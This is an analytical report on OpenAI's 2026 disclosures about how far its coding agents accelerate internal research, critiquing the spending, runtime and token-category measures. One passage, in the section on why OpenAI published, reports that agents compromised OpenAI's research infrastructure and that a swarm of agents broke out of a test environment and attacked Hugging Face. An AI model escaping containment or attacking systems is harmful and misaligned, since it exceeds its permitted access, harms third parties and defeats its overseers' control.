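# Growth in OpenAI's internal research activity from agent use during 2026

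## What OpenAI reported in September 2026

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (the September report), with figures on how much of its AI research its own AI systems now do. Between January and August, researchers' use of coding agents rose steeply and they contributed code faster. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. Agent output grew in every category of research work. People still set the priorities, decided which results to pursue, and steered the harder tasks. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention to redirect the agent.

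Governments are interested in these figures about OpenAI's internal software because of recursive self-improvement (RSI), a cycle in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. OpenAI used the abbreviation throughout the September report without spelling it out, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) remarked in a blog note also titled *Research acceleration*.

The term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) has a weak sense and a strong one. OpenAI used the weak sense, in which AI development "is itself accelerated by AI", in its June policy blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), and said it already saw early signs of this. Kahn (2026) used the strong sense in a Fortune article, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describing RSI as models designing and building the next generation with little human intervention. The September figures are evidence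 about RSI in the weak sense. OpenAI does not claim to have achieved it in the strong sense, and wrote that it does not yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI", where "aligned" means that the systems keep to human intentions and values.

### Coding agents in a research lab

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a goal in words, then reads and edits code, runs programs and reports back. OpenAI's coding agent is Codex. AI labs adopted agents in stages. According to *When AI builds itself*, by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, people at that company wrote their code by hand until about 2023. They then began asking chatbots for short snippets and copying them into a text editor. From 2025, agents wrote and edited code on their own, sometimes whole files.

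If a training run crashes overnight, a researcher can give the logs to an agent and ask what went wrong. The agent reads them, guesses the cause, changes a file, restarts a small version of the run and checks whether the error comes back. If it does, the agent tries something else. This may take minutes or hours, during which the researcher can start a second agent on another problem. An agent can also start other agents, called subagents, and OpenAI includes those when it counts how many agents a researcher has running at once. Some of the work is not programming in the usual sense. *How agents are transforming work* lists automation, data transformation and structured analysis among the things OpenAI's non-technical staff do with Codex.

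Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. OpenAI converts the tokens its researchers use into dollars at the public API prices for its models, which are not the company's own costs. It measures running time in agent-workdays. Each agent-workday is eight hours of running time, added up across all agents running in parallel, regardless of what they produce. By mid-August, the research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor.

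### From an idea to a core training run

In its September report, OpenAI described much of AI research as a labor-intensive process with the single goal of getting an improvement into one of its core models. It named the steps, and an invented example shows what each involves.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model gives up too early on long problems, and that a different reward during training would fix this. To design the improvement, the researcher has to decide exactly what the model will be rewarded for. The team then needs an evaluation to tell a real gain from luck, perhaps a few hundred long problems with known answers and a program that scores the model's attempts. Someone also has to write the infrastructure to test the idea across many chips, because a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one.

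While the test runs, people have to catch bugs and unsafe or misaligned behavior. The model in the example might learn to pad its answers if the new reward favors length. If the idea passes the test, the team adds it to a core training run, where it has to work alongside everyone else's changes.

OpenAI explained that the steps depend on one another, so a failure at any of them, such as a broken evaluation, can hold up the whole loop. Agents can help with any of the steps, but OpenAI found writing code and running experiments the easiest to count. The company warned that research as a whole will probably speed up by less than those counts increase.

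It also offered some anecdotal evidence about a less visible part of the loop, the hours researchers lose when internal tools fail. Several teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues troubleshoot experiments. Attendance has fallen in 2026, and one team has stopped holding the sessions. (Kahn's article has several teams stopping. OpenAI reported only one.)

### The intern goal

In the September report, OpenAI also announced that it had reached one of the internal research goals that its chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made public on 28 October 2025, in a livestream about its new corporate structure (OpenAI, 2025). Pachocki measured progress by how long a person would need to do the tasks that models can do. He then estimated this time at about five hours, citing models that matched the best human contestants at events such as the International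 Olympiad in Informatics.

He then said that by September 2026 OpenAI planned to have "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers", using a significant amount of computing power. By March 2028 it wanted a "fully automated AI researcher", a system that could deliver larger research projects autonomously. Pachocki said the dates might be quite wrong, and Altman said, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before."

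Altman also liked a dated target because he thought the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) had become "hugely overloaded". Asked in the same livestream when AGI would arrive, he said he would rather aim for an automated researcher and define what that means. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, the source of the quotation, described the intern as a coming consumer product, a ChatGPT that could read a paper and compare it with other work, but Pachocki had been talking about OpenAI's own researchers.

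OpenAI's description of the intern changed over the following year. In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026), published in MIT Technology Review, reported that the target was an "autonomous AI research intern" that could handle tasks of a few days. In September OpenAI defined the intern as AI that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", among them jobs that would keep an experienced researcher busy for several days. It said it had reached the goal "according to our measurements".

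In October 2025 Pachocki said the interns would make researchers meaningfully faster, but the September definition describes a kind of task the system can do. A system could meet that definition without making researchers faster, for instance if writing the instructions and checking the result took a researcher as long as doing the job. OpenAI does think its agents do both. It wrote that the findings fit a broad impression among its staff that the tools are meaningfully accelerating research. But an impression is weaker evidence than a measurement, and OpenAI based its claim to have met the goal on the measurements.

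"Under human direction" is also more modest than "autonomous", but perhaps fairer, since nobody expects an intern to choose the research program. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* sensibly explains the phrase to mean that people decide what needs doing and several agents take on bounded pieces of it.

The larger problem is that OpenAI did not say what share of multi-day tasks the system must complete to meet the definition, or how much direction is too much. Read literally, "can carry out" is a very weak requirement. OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and then judged the result, so Kahn was right to tell his readers that the company had met the target "according to its own metrics". These problems do not make the announcement false, but an outsider learns more from the figures behind it than from the word "intern".

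### Why OpenAI published

OpenAI said it published the data so that the public could have a say in how highly capable AI develops, arguing that people cannot do this without knowing what is happening inside the leading labs. In *Research acceleration*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a newly hired employee collected posts by colleagues on the project. One colleague wrote that recursive self-improvement (RSI) could become the most important contributor to AI capabilities within a few years, yet "by default it will only be seen inside a few frontier AI labs", and asked other AI companies to publish the same kind of data. The new employee hoped that AI safety organizations would also publish such data, so that people could see whether AI was speeding up capabilities or safety more. One reader found some of the information useful but could not tell who it was for, since experts would find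 it unsurprising and everyone else would struggle to follow it.

In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published nine days after the livestream, OpenAI had already called for labs and governments to measure and report on AI's effects on an ongoing basis. In its June 2026 blueprint, it proposed a federal law that would require AI companies to publish, among other things, how they track progress toward RSI, with redactions for security and trade secrets. Developers would share their measurements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for evaluating AI models, and qualified outside assessors would check them periodically. In the September report, OpenAI repeated that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress, and promised to keep publishing without a law.

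The blueprint also said that policymakers lack reliable ways to measure progress toward RSI, and OpenAI wanted CAISI to develop them urgently. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an outside commentary on the blueprint from the Institute for Security and Technology, objected that the most important requirements rest on methods that do not yet exist, including metrics for RSI, and that the blueprint covers years of development work in single sentences. Three months after the blueprint, OpenAI published its own measurements, which it called preliminary. It mentioned no outside check of the results.

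OpenAI has interests here too. It sells Codex, so evidence that its own researchers rely on it is good advertising. The blueprint also proposes that federal law override state laws on the same frontier risks, which would suit OpenAI because it now answers to several states. However, the September report includes information that is unusual in advertising, such as the human interventions and a full section on the failure of OpenAI's safeguards that summer.

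On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it uses for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The pause followed an incident in which, as Kahn reported, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 7 August, OpenAI further limited where researchers could run a new model, Astra, after it showed early signs of dangerous hacking ability.

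In the week after that, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by another 59.2 percent. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the loss. OpenAI concluded that anyone who wants to slow AI development by restricting particular models should consider where the freed computing power will go. The report's mid-August figures are also slightly harder to interpret because they come from an unusual few weeks.

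### The November report, and who counts as a researcher

OpenAI published a follow-up on 18 November 2026, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), or the November report, with data up to October. "Jagged" means that AI systems do very well at some tasks and badly at others that look no harder. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. The company also said that humans "are still central to AI development" (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, TechRadar, 2026).

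OpenAI also reorganized the November report into inputs, process and outputs. Inputs include agent use, its cost relative to human labor and how researchers spend their time. Process covers research activity and researchers' own views of the tools. The outputs are lines of code, experiments and a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into a single measure of a model's general ability. The new layout is an improvement because it makes heavy agent use, which is only an expense until it produces something, harder to mistake for a result. Even so, code and experiments are outputs only in a loose sense, since a lab can produce a great deal of both without producing a better model.

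Two notes in the appendix to the September report affect nearly every figure in it. The first says that OpenAI uses "researcher" for any member of its research organization, including people who build infrastructure, manage projects or support the work in other ways. The "median researcher" is the middle person in this mixed group, ranked by agent use, and may not be a scientist. The figures overstate how far agents have entered scientific work if infrastructure engineers use agents more than scientists do, but understate it if project managers pull the median down. OpenAI did not publish a breakdown that would show which is the case.

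The second note is that the usage figures cover most of the agents' activity, but not all, because the tools change so quickly. The true total at any moment is therefore higher than the published one. Growth over time is harder to judge. If researchers moved during the year from a tool that OpenAI did not track to one that it did, some of the recorded growth would be existing activity that had not been counted before. If they moved the other way, the real growth was faster than the charts show.

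## Usage logs: how much the agents ran

OpenAI takes three measures of agent use from its logs: what the use would cost at API prices, how long the agents run, and how many run at once. All three rose in 2026, at different rates. After August, this cost grew faster than running time, which suggests that some of its growth came from agent work becoming more expensive per hour.

### Spending at API prices

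OpenAI wrote in September that the median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of the year. By mid-August, the median had risen to more than $600 of inference (running models, as opposed to training them) a day, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000.

The September report shows the months in between only as a line on a chart, but two readers put numbers to it. Willison (2026) described a line that stays near zero until February and then climbs in stages. The investor Tunguz (2026), in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, read off a value for late March. With the October figure from the November report, the series looks like this:

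| Time in 2026 | Median researcher's daily use, API prices | Source |
|---|---|---|
| To February | near zero | Willison |
| Late March | $14 | Tunguz |
| April | about $50 | Willison |
| June | about $150 | Willison |
| Into July | $150 to $165 | Willison |
| Mid-August | over $600 | OpenAI, September |
| October | $2,400 | OpenAI, November |

The low values at the start should be read with care, because a median can jump when total use hardly changes. Suppose that 49 of 100 researchers each use $100 of agent time a day and the other 51 use none. The median is zero. If two more people start using $100 a day each, the median becomes $100, although total use has grown by only 4 percent. Some of the rise in early spring may have happened this way, as agents spread from just under half of the research organization to just over half. This cannot explain the summer rise, because nearly everyone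 at the company was using Codex by then, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a 2026 paper by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, a group of OpenAI staff and outside academics.

News coverage of the November report also gave a figure of $23,000 a day, but accounts differ on whom it describes. Udinmwen wrote of "top researchers" and "up to $23,000", which implies a maximum. The Japanese news site Gigazine gave it as the figure for the top 10 percent. Gigazine's version is more plausible because one OpenAI engineer has run up about $43,000 a day. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes the bill of that engineer, Steinberger, who created the agent framework OpenClaw before joining the company.

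"The top 10 percent" could still mean either the threshold for the top tenth or the average within it. The September figures suggest the threshold. In August the 90th percentile was about 12 times the median, and $23,000 is a little under 10 times the October median. An average for the top tenth should be further from the median than the threshold is. If $23,000 is the threshold, use at the 90th percentile roughly tripled between August and October while the median quadrupled, so the middle of the organization was catching up slightly with its heaviest users.

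The August figures imply that average spending was at least $940 per researcher. The top tenth spent $7,000 or more each, which contributes at least $700 to the average. The next four-tenths spent at least the median of $600 each, which contributes at least another $240. The average was therefore more than one and a half times the median, even if the bottom half spent nothing. This matters for the running-time figures below because OpenAI computes them from totals, which a small number of very heavy users can raise substantially.

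### How fast spending doubled

Emberson and Yafah Edelman used breakpoint fits to estimate the growth rate for Epoch AI in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Exponential growth is usually plotted on a logarithmic scale, where a constant doubling time appears as a straight line. A breakpoint fit divides the series into stretches and fits a straight line to each, choosing the dates where the line bends so that it matches the data as closely as possible. The slope of the latest stretch gives the recent doubling time, excluding the slow months at the start.

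Dividing the number of days between two dated values by the number of doublings gives a rough doubling time. The value rose from $14 in late March to $600 in mid-August, a factor of about 43, or 5.4 doublings over about 143 days. Each doubling therefore took about 26 days, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate.

But the median rose unevenly between those two values. By Willison's reading, it barely moved between June and July, then roughly quadrupled within weeks. On his figures, the doubling time was nearly two months from April to July and about two weeks from July to August. Willison guessed that the August jump came from researchers getting access to a new model, GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, spending rises in steps when better models arrive, and "doubling every month" is an average over steps of uneven size. The next doubling would then depend more on the next model than on how much time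 has passed.

The estimate was consistent with data published later. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* dates it to 5 October 2026, six weeks before OpenAI published the October median. The rise from $600 to $2,400 is two doublings, each of which took between 24 and 39 days, depending on which part of October the figure describes. The median therefore kept doubling roughly monthly for at least two more months. This growth cannot continue for very long, because twelve more monthly doublings would take the median researcher from $2,400 to almost $10 million a day.

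Dollar figures depend on both the number of tokens and the price of each, while a token count leaves out price. Johnston and colleagues found that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many output tokens per month in June 2026 as in November 2025. That is a doubling about every 38 days, over a period that ended before the August jump. A large part of the growth in the first half of the year therefore came from increased use rather than price changes.

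Another advantage of the token count is that it covers Codex and ChatGPT together, so moving the same work from the chatbot to the agent would not by itself raise the total. This rules out the most obvious way existing activity could be mistaken for new activity, although the count does not cover every tool a researcher might have used.

Agent use also grew faster in research than in other departments. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports a 56-fold increase for the median user in research, compared with 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal. These figures don't show which department used agents most, since engineers, for instance, may have started from a higher base.

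### List price, real cost and the price of labor

Dollar figures such as $600 or $2,400 a day are based on list prices. Mink pointed out in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that these do not show the company's internal cost. Some coverage still described the figures as spending. Fortune (2026) called the September figures computing costs, and TechRadar's headline in November referred to compute bills. Tunguz wrote of researchers spending up to $2.5 million a year on inference, which is what $7,000 a day comes to over 365 days.

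That cost consists mainly of chips, data centers and electricity, plus whatever else OpenAI could have done with the same chips. It might be well below the list price, which has to include a profit, or close to it when chips are scarce and paying customers are waiting. Outside customers don't all pay list price either, so the price of an hour of agent work depends on who is buying it and how. The Next Web reported that OpenAI let users of OpenClaw run autonomous agents through Codex on a subscription of $23 a month, while Anthropic blocked such agents from its flat-rate subscriptions because it considered the arrangement economically unsustainable.

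List prices are useful for this measurement because they are public and give more weight to tokens from large, expensive models than to tokens from small, cheap ones. That weighting makes sense if the expensive model does more useful work per token, but it is misleading when the price changes and the work does not. Suppose a researcher has an agent fix the same kind of bug every day, then switches to a model that costs three times as much per token. If the new model uses as many tokens as the old one, recorded spending triples while the number of bugs fixed stays the same. A price cut would hide growth in the same way. The September report does not separate the effect of using more tokens from the effect of paying more per token, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the August jump came from a change of model.

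OpenAI's November report also compared agent usage with the cost of human labor. The result depends heavily on what the agents actually cost OpenAI to run, which the company does not publish. In a hypothetical case, a researcher uses $2,400 of agent time at list prices on each of 250 working days, or $600,000 a year. If the researcher's salary, stock and overheads also come to $600,000, the company spends as much on the agents as on the researcher. But if the agents actually cost OpenAI a third of list price, it spends $200,000 on them, and the researcher is still by far the larger expense.

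The comparison is also between two inputs. A high ratio would show that OpenAI is willing to commit a lot of computing power to agents. Since it could use or sell that power elsewhere, this is some evidence that it finds agents worth having. It is weaker evidence that any particular researcher finds them useful, because the September report mentions no personal budgets, and people have less reason to stop using something that is no longer useful if they don't pay for it.

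Mink argued that early access to new models and large inference budgets could compound the leading labs' advantage. To use agents as much as the median OpenAI researcher did in October, a university group would have to pay $2,400 per person per day, while OpenAI pays only for the computing power. OpenAI's staff may also have had the models for months before the group got access.

### Running time

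Running time avoids the problem of prices. If a researcher starts four agents and each runs for six hours, that is 24 agent-hours, or three agent-workdays of eight hours each. The total is the same even if the researcher spent only ten minutes writing the instructions.

Until June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, agents ran 3.1 hours for every hour of human work. eWeek converted this to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour workday and correctly warned that it does not establish a 3.1-fold gain in productivity.

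A single agent would log about 24.8 agent-hours a day if it never stopped. Tunguz's title refers to this round-the-clock use, which he compared to a factory moving from one shift to three, with the same machines running through the night. The average is lower if the agents also run at weekends, when most people do not work. Five days at 24.8 agent-hours come to 124, and a week has 168 hours, so on average less than one agent per researcher would be running at any given moment.

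There is no reason to expect an hour of agent time to be worth an hour of a researcher's time, so the 3.1 figure does not imply a threefold speed-up. The hours an agent spends on a wrong idea count in full. If three agents try to fix the same bug and the researcher keeps one of the fixes, the time of all three counts. An agent may also spend much of its time waiting, and the September report does not specify whether waiting counts as running. If it does, an agent that checks a training run every few minutes through the night could log a full agent-workday for very little activity. Monitoring training runs is one of the uses that grew this year.

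Running time can also understate how much the agents contribute. An agent can sometimes do a day of a person's work in ten minutes, which adds almost nothing to the total. A model that works twice as fast would halve the running time for the same job. The 3.1 figure therefore measures activity, and is neither an estimate of the agents' contribution nor an upper limit on it.

The 3.1 figure also doesn't describe a typical researcher. It is an average, which OpenAI calculates by dividing the agents' total running time by total human labor, and the spending figures show how unequal use is. A group of ten would also average 3.1 if nine people had one agent-workday each and the tenth had 22. That would mean roughly one agent running during office hours for each of the nine, and about seven running day and night for the tenth.

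The November report gives 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day for October, an elevenfold rise. This implies a starting level of about 0.5, or four hours of running time per researcher per day. That fits the September report, in which, until June, agents ran for less time than people worked, and it places the baseline before the summer.

Running time grew by about 84 percent from August to October, from 3.1 to 5.7, if the two ratios have the same denominator. OpenAI gave the August figure per workday of human labor and the October figure per researcher per day. These are the same if "day" means a working day and every researcher counts as one workday of labor. If OpenAI instead averaged over all seven days of the week, 5.7 a day would be about 40 a week, or 8 for each of five working days, and the growth would be 2.6-fold rather than 1.8-fold. Vacations and part-time work would also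 shift the comparison a little.

Even the higher of these is well below the fourfold rise in median spending over the same two months, and below the roughly threefold rise at the 90th percentile. An hour of agent time seems to have become more expensive, perhaps because researchers moved to models with higher prices or because the agents read and wrote more tokens per hour. The comparison is imperfect because it sets the median and 90th percentile of spending against an average of running time, but it is still a good reason not to apply Epoch AI's monthly doubling to agent activity in general. On the figures above, running time took between five weeks and three months to double after mid-August, and the most natural reading of "day" puts it closer to three months.

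### Agents running at once

The third measure is the number of researchers who had four or more agents, including subagents, running at once at some point in the day. A chart in OpenAI's September report shows this number rising.

Both choices make the threshold easier to reach. If a researcher runs one agent from nine to five, and at noon it starts three subagents that spend two minutes searching different parts of the code, the day's peak is four. Someone who directs four separate projects all day has the same peak. The first researcher is using an agent much as people did a year ago, while the second has a new kind of job, closer to managing a small team.

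For comparison outside the research organization, Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10 percent of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. OpenAI's measure is stricter, requiring at least four agents at once within a single day. The two measures cannot be compared directly, but the paper suggests that only a minority of Codex users were still running several agents together in the first half of 2026.

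A researcher can have a higher peak than a colleague but less running time. If one researcher runs eight agents for half an hour, that is four agent-hours, or half an agent-workday. A colleague who runs one agent for 24 hours logs three agent-workdays, six times as much. A rise in the number of people with high peaks therefore suggests that researchers, or their agents, are dividing up work more often, but it does not show how much work they are dividing.

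Subagents also complicate the running-time figures. OpenAI said it includes subagents in its chart of simultaneous agents. eWeek, relying on an account by the site MLQ, applied that statement to the 3.1 ratio too, which is a reasonable reading of "total agent runtime". If that reading is correct, a software change alone could raise both measures. Suppose a new version of Codex gives a job to five subagents where the old version worked through it alone. Every researcher who uses it that day would count as running four or more agents, even if their requests hadn't changed. If each subagent also has to read the same files before starting, total running time would rise too, even if the job finished sooner.

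## Classified tokens: what work the agents did

For the September report, OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of research work and compared August with January, because figures for spending and running time do not distinguish an agent that writes a training program from one that watches it run. Output rose in every category. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January and kept growing, while technical help and the monitoring of runs also increased notably. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of the total.

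### How Epoch AI built the categories

The categories come from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho published in June. O\*NET is a US database that lists the tasks and skills involved in about 1,000 occupations. Economists use it to estimate, for instance, how many jobs AI might affect. It is too coarse for AI research. The closest entry to a researcher at a leading lab is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first task listed there, analyzing problems and developing solutions involving hardware and software, could describe almost anything an AI engineer does.

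The researchers wanted a more detailed list of tasks because they thought forecasters relied too much on trends in things that are easy to measure, such as computing power. They called this "streetlighting", after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. They reviewed earlier literature, brainstormed tasks and grouped them into six categories, with more than sixty tasks in total. Their rule was to split a task whenever AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. They divided work that depends on research taste more finely, because people disagree about how soon AI will have any. They considered arranging the list by stage of training, but tasks such as writing experiment code would then have appeared several times.

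The O\*NET program finds new tasks for its official database by collecting suggestions from people who do the job or are experts on it (Klein, Pontikes and colleagues, 2025, *Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O\*NET System*). Denain, Kwon and Ho instead started from their reading and their own ideas, then asked AI researchers to correct the result. An earlier Epoch AI study, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, had noted that people building AI benchmarks chose tasks piecemeal, by what intuitively seemed relevant. The new list is much more systematic, but it still depends a good deal on intuition.

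The Epoch AI newsletter post that presented the list called it a first attempt, and a notice on the newsletter says that posts give their writers' views, not necessarily the organization's. OpenAI was using the list less than three months later. Any gaps in the list would affect the results, because tokens from a missing task would be counted in another category, probably the one that looks most similar.

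### The six phases

OpenAI calls the six categories phases. The table applies them to the earlier invented example of a new reward for a model that gives up too early on long problems.

| Phase | What it covers | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Choosing whether this idea or a rival one gets the larger test |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Defining exactly what the model will be rewarded for |
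| Build | Code and datasets | Writing the training code and collecting long problems with known answers |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Watching the test overnight and restarting it after a crash |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Checking whether scores rose because the answers are better or only because they are longer |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Writing a memo for the team in charge of the core training run |

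Epoch AI subdivides each phase. Under Run, it lists monitoring runs, operating the hardware, and keeping models reliable for users. Monitoring includes spotting a problem during a run and restoring the run to a healthy state. OpenAI described its results at about this level of detail. Its categories include one for monitoring runs and one for research and infrastructure code. OpenAI did not explain in the text where technical help belongs. If an agent works out why a job crashed and repairs the script, its output could reasonably count as technical help, running experiments, or code.

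OpenAI based the comparison on output tokens, the text that a model writes rather than reads. To sort them, a person or a program has to assign each stretch of an agent's work to a category and add up the tokens in each one. OpenAI did not describe how it did this for the research categories. It probably used an AI classifier, as it did in the same report to judge whether agents succeeded at their tasks. Johnston and colleagues also used an automated, privacy-protecting pipeline to study how people use Codex.

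The results depend on how much text the classifier labels at once. Suppose an agent writes 1,500 tokens comparing two experiments, then 60,000 tokens of code for the one the researcher picks. If the classifier gives the whole session a single label, all 61,500 tokens count as code. If it labels each message, 1,500 tokens count as planning, about 2 percent of the session.

### Growth in every category

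Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reproduced the chart with a caption stating that all categories of research activity had increased since the start of the year, which is very similar to OpenAI's own wording. But the chart shows only the agents' output, which is one part of the research. If a researcher wrote a script by hand in January and has an agent write the same kind of script in August, agent output increases even though the amount of research stays the same.

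Growth in every category is also less impressive when the total is growing this fast. Johnston and colleagues found a 50-fold rise in output for the median researcher. Even if total output grew only tenfold, a category would shrink only if its share fell by more than nine-tenths. A category that fell from 10 percent of the total to 2 percent would still double in size.

The hypothetical figures below, in millions of tokens a day, show how different the two ways of looking at the data can be.

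| Category | January | Share | August | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and infrastructure code | 70 | 70% | 550 | 55% |
| Technical help | 10 | 10% | 190 | 19% |
| Monitoring runs | 10 | 10% | 170 | 17% |
| High-level planning | 2 | 2% | 10 | 1% |
| Everything else | 8 | 8% | 80 | 8% |
| Total | 100 | 100% | 1,000 | 100% |

In this example, code tokens grow almost eightfold, but their share drops by 15 percentage points. Planning tokens grow fivefold, and their share halves. One could accurately report both that every category grew and that agents had become less focused on code and planning.

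OpenAI must have meant the amount of output, since shares add up to 100 percent and cannot all rise. The finding therefore largely restates the growth in total use. Changes in share would show more about what researchers use agents for, but OpenAI's text gives no percentages and is ambiguous. OpenAI calls code the dominant category in January but doesn't say whether it still was in August. The "notable increases" in technical help and monitoring could mean that both gained share, or only that both grew a lot. An earlier OpenAI chart, in *How agents are transforming work*, showed each kind of work as a share of a department's output tokens. OpenAI could publish the same breakdown for research without revealing much about the research itself.

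OpenAI also concluded more broadly that researchers are increasingly delegating "higher level and longer-horizon tasks". Johnston and colleagues provide some outside support for the part about longer tasks. They found that the share of individual Codex users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold during the first half of 2026. But one such request is enough for a user to count, so the share would rise somewhat even if people just made more requests of every length.

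The classified tokens are weaker evidence for the claim about higher-level tasks. Looking after a training run or explaining an error message is not obviously higher-level work than writing the code, and planning, which clearly is, stayed a very small category. The results do suggest that agents have spread from writing code into the work around it. Monitoring is sensible to hand over, and agents later proved fairly good at it, with Udinmwen reporting a 79 percent success rate.

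### Why tokens are a poor measure of labor

Stating a decision takes fewer tokens than writing code, so token counts can understate the value of a decision. Suppose one agent reads the results of three experiments and recommends, in 200 tokens, that the researcher stop two of them. Another agent writes 20,000 tokens of code to load a dataset. By token count, the second agent did a hundred times as much work. But if the recommendation was right, the first may have freed a week of computing time on a large cluster.

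The small share of tokens for planning is weak evidence that agents contribute little to it. In a fully automated lab, where agents made every decision about what to study and what to drop, they would still write far more code than plans, so planning would still be a minimal fraction of their tokens. The share would also be small in a lab where people made all the decisions. Telling which kind of lab OpenAI is closer to requires other evidence, such as its statement that people still set the research priorities and what its researchers think of the agents' judgment.

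The category may also miss some planning. An agent that writes an experiment must choose how many examples to test and what to compare the result with, and these choices would probably count as code. Researchers might also talk through their plans in ChatGPT, but OpenAI classified only coding-agent tokens. This probably leaves out little planning, because Johnston and colleagues found that Codex had largely replaced business use of ChatGPT inside the company. But many models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If OpenAI counted this reasoning as output, a hard decision could take thousands of tokens, and the low figure for planning would be slightly stronger evidence that agents did little of it.

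Counting output tokens also gives more weight to writing than to reading. An agent that monitors a run might read a log of 50,000 tokens every hour and write one line to report that nothing is wrong. *How Do Coding Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes both input and output tokens in "token consumption". Monitoring would probably look larger by that definition, although agents also read a lot of code before they change any.

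The same bias affects OpenAI's findings about other departments. OpenAI reported that more than a quarter of the work business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding. If it measured that work in output tokens, as it did in the accompanying chart, coding may account for a much smaller share of those employees' requests or time.

Token counts are also hard to compare over time because the number of tokens per task can change. When the value of agent use rose again in the fall, OpenAI listed changes in the models' behavior and in their harnesses among the possible reasons, according to EconoTimes. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and decides when to run it. If a new harness makes an agent check a training run every five minutes instead of every hour, the agent writes twelve times as many status reports about the same run. Failed attempts also add tokens.

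Time is a better unit than tokens for many purposes, and OpenAI used it to measure people's work. In the November report, it counted researchers' contributions in workweeks. Contributions to safety and alignment rose 77 percent from January through September, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. EconoTimes relayed OpenAI's warning that the count is a proxy for where people directed their effort and does not cover all the time they worked. A researcher who spends a week deciding whether to drop a project would count for about as much as one who spends the week programming. However, the workweeks can't be compared with the agents' tokens, because OpenAI sorted workweeks by research area and tokens by type of work.

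Even a perfect measure of agent labor would not show how much of each kind of work people still do. Agents could write 90 percent of the code and do 5 percent of the monitoring, or the reverse, and token counts alone would not show which. Epoch AI's list includes a scale better suited to this question. It rates how far AI automates each task, from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large chunks under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and corrects it.

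OpenAI's research intern seems to belong at 3 or 4 for some tasks and lower for others. The authors admitted that their ratings were quite subjective. They suggested also using the list to survey how much AI helps with each task and to classify a company's usage logs, as OpenAI did. Classifying logs was probably the easiest suggestion for a company that already had them, but it measures how much agents write in each category, while the ratings estimate how much of the work agents have taken over.

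### Fewer questions for human colleagues

OpenAI has some evidence of that kind for technical help. Researchers can post technical problems in internal channels, where other teams answer. OpenAI's September report shows that the number of new threads per day in one of the main channels fell. Attendance at office hours also fell, and the one team that ended its sessions did so to work on other improvements to its systems.

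This evidence avoids most of the problems with token counts. A model that writes longer answers would raise the token count for technical help, but it would not by itself stop people from asking their colleagues. The evidence from the channel and the office hours also does not come from the usage logs, so a classifier error would not affect it.

The decline may have other causes. Researchers may be asking their questions elsewhere. OpenAI wrote that, to its knowledge, the questions had not moved to another human-run technical support channel, but researchers could also be asking in private messages, in their team's chat or in person. They may also be adding questions to existing threads, which would reduce the number of top-level posts but not the number of questions.

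Alternatively, people may have had less to ask about. Better tools and clearer instructions would lead to fewer questions even if nobody consulted an agent, and at least one support team was spending its time improving its systems. Agents may have helped with those improvements, in which case they would have contributed to the drop in questions by building better infrastructure rather than by answering questions about it.

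A drop in research activity is a less likely explanation for the fall in posts, because experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. More experiments should lead to more problems, so questions per experiment probably fell faster than the number of posts. OpenAI also hired people for safety work during the year, and new employees usually ask more questions than experienced ones.

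The last few weeks before the September report are harder to interpret. Researchers would have had fewer crashes to ask about because there were fewer runs during the July shutdown and the training pause. But they also had to rebuild their workflows under the new restrictions, which should have raised many questions. A decline that was already under way in the spring would be much better evidence for the agents' role than one that began in late July.

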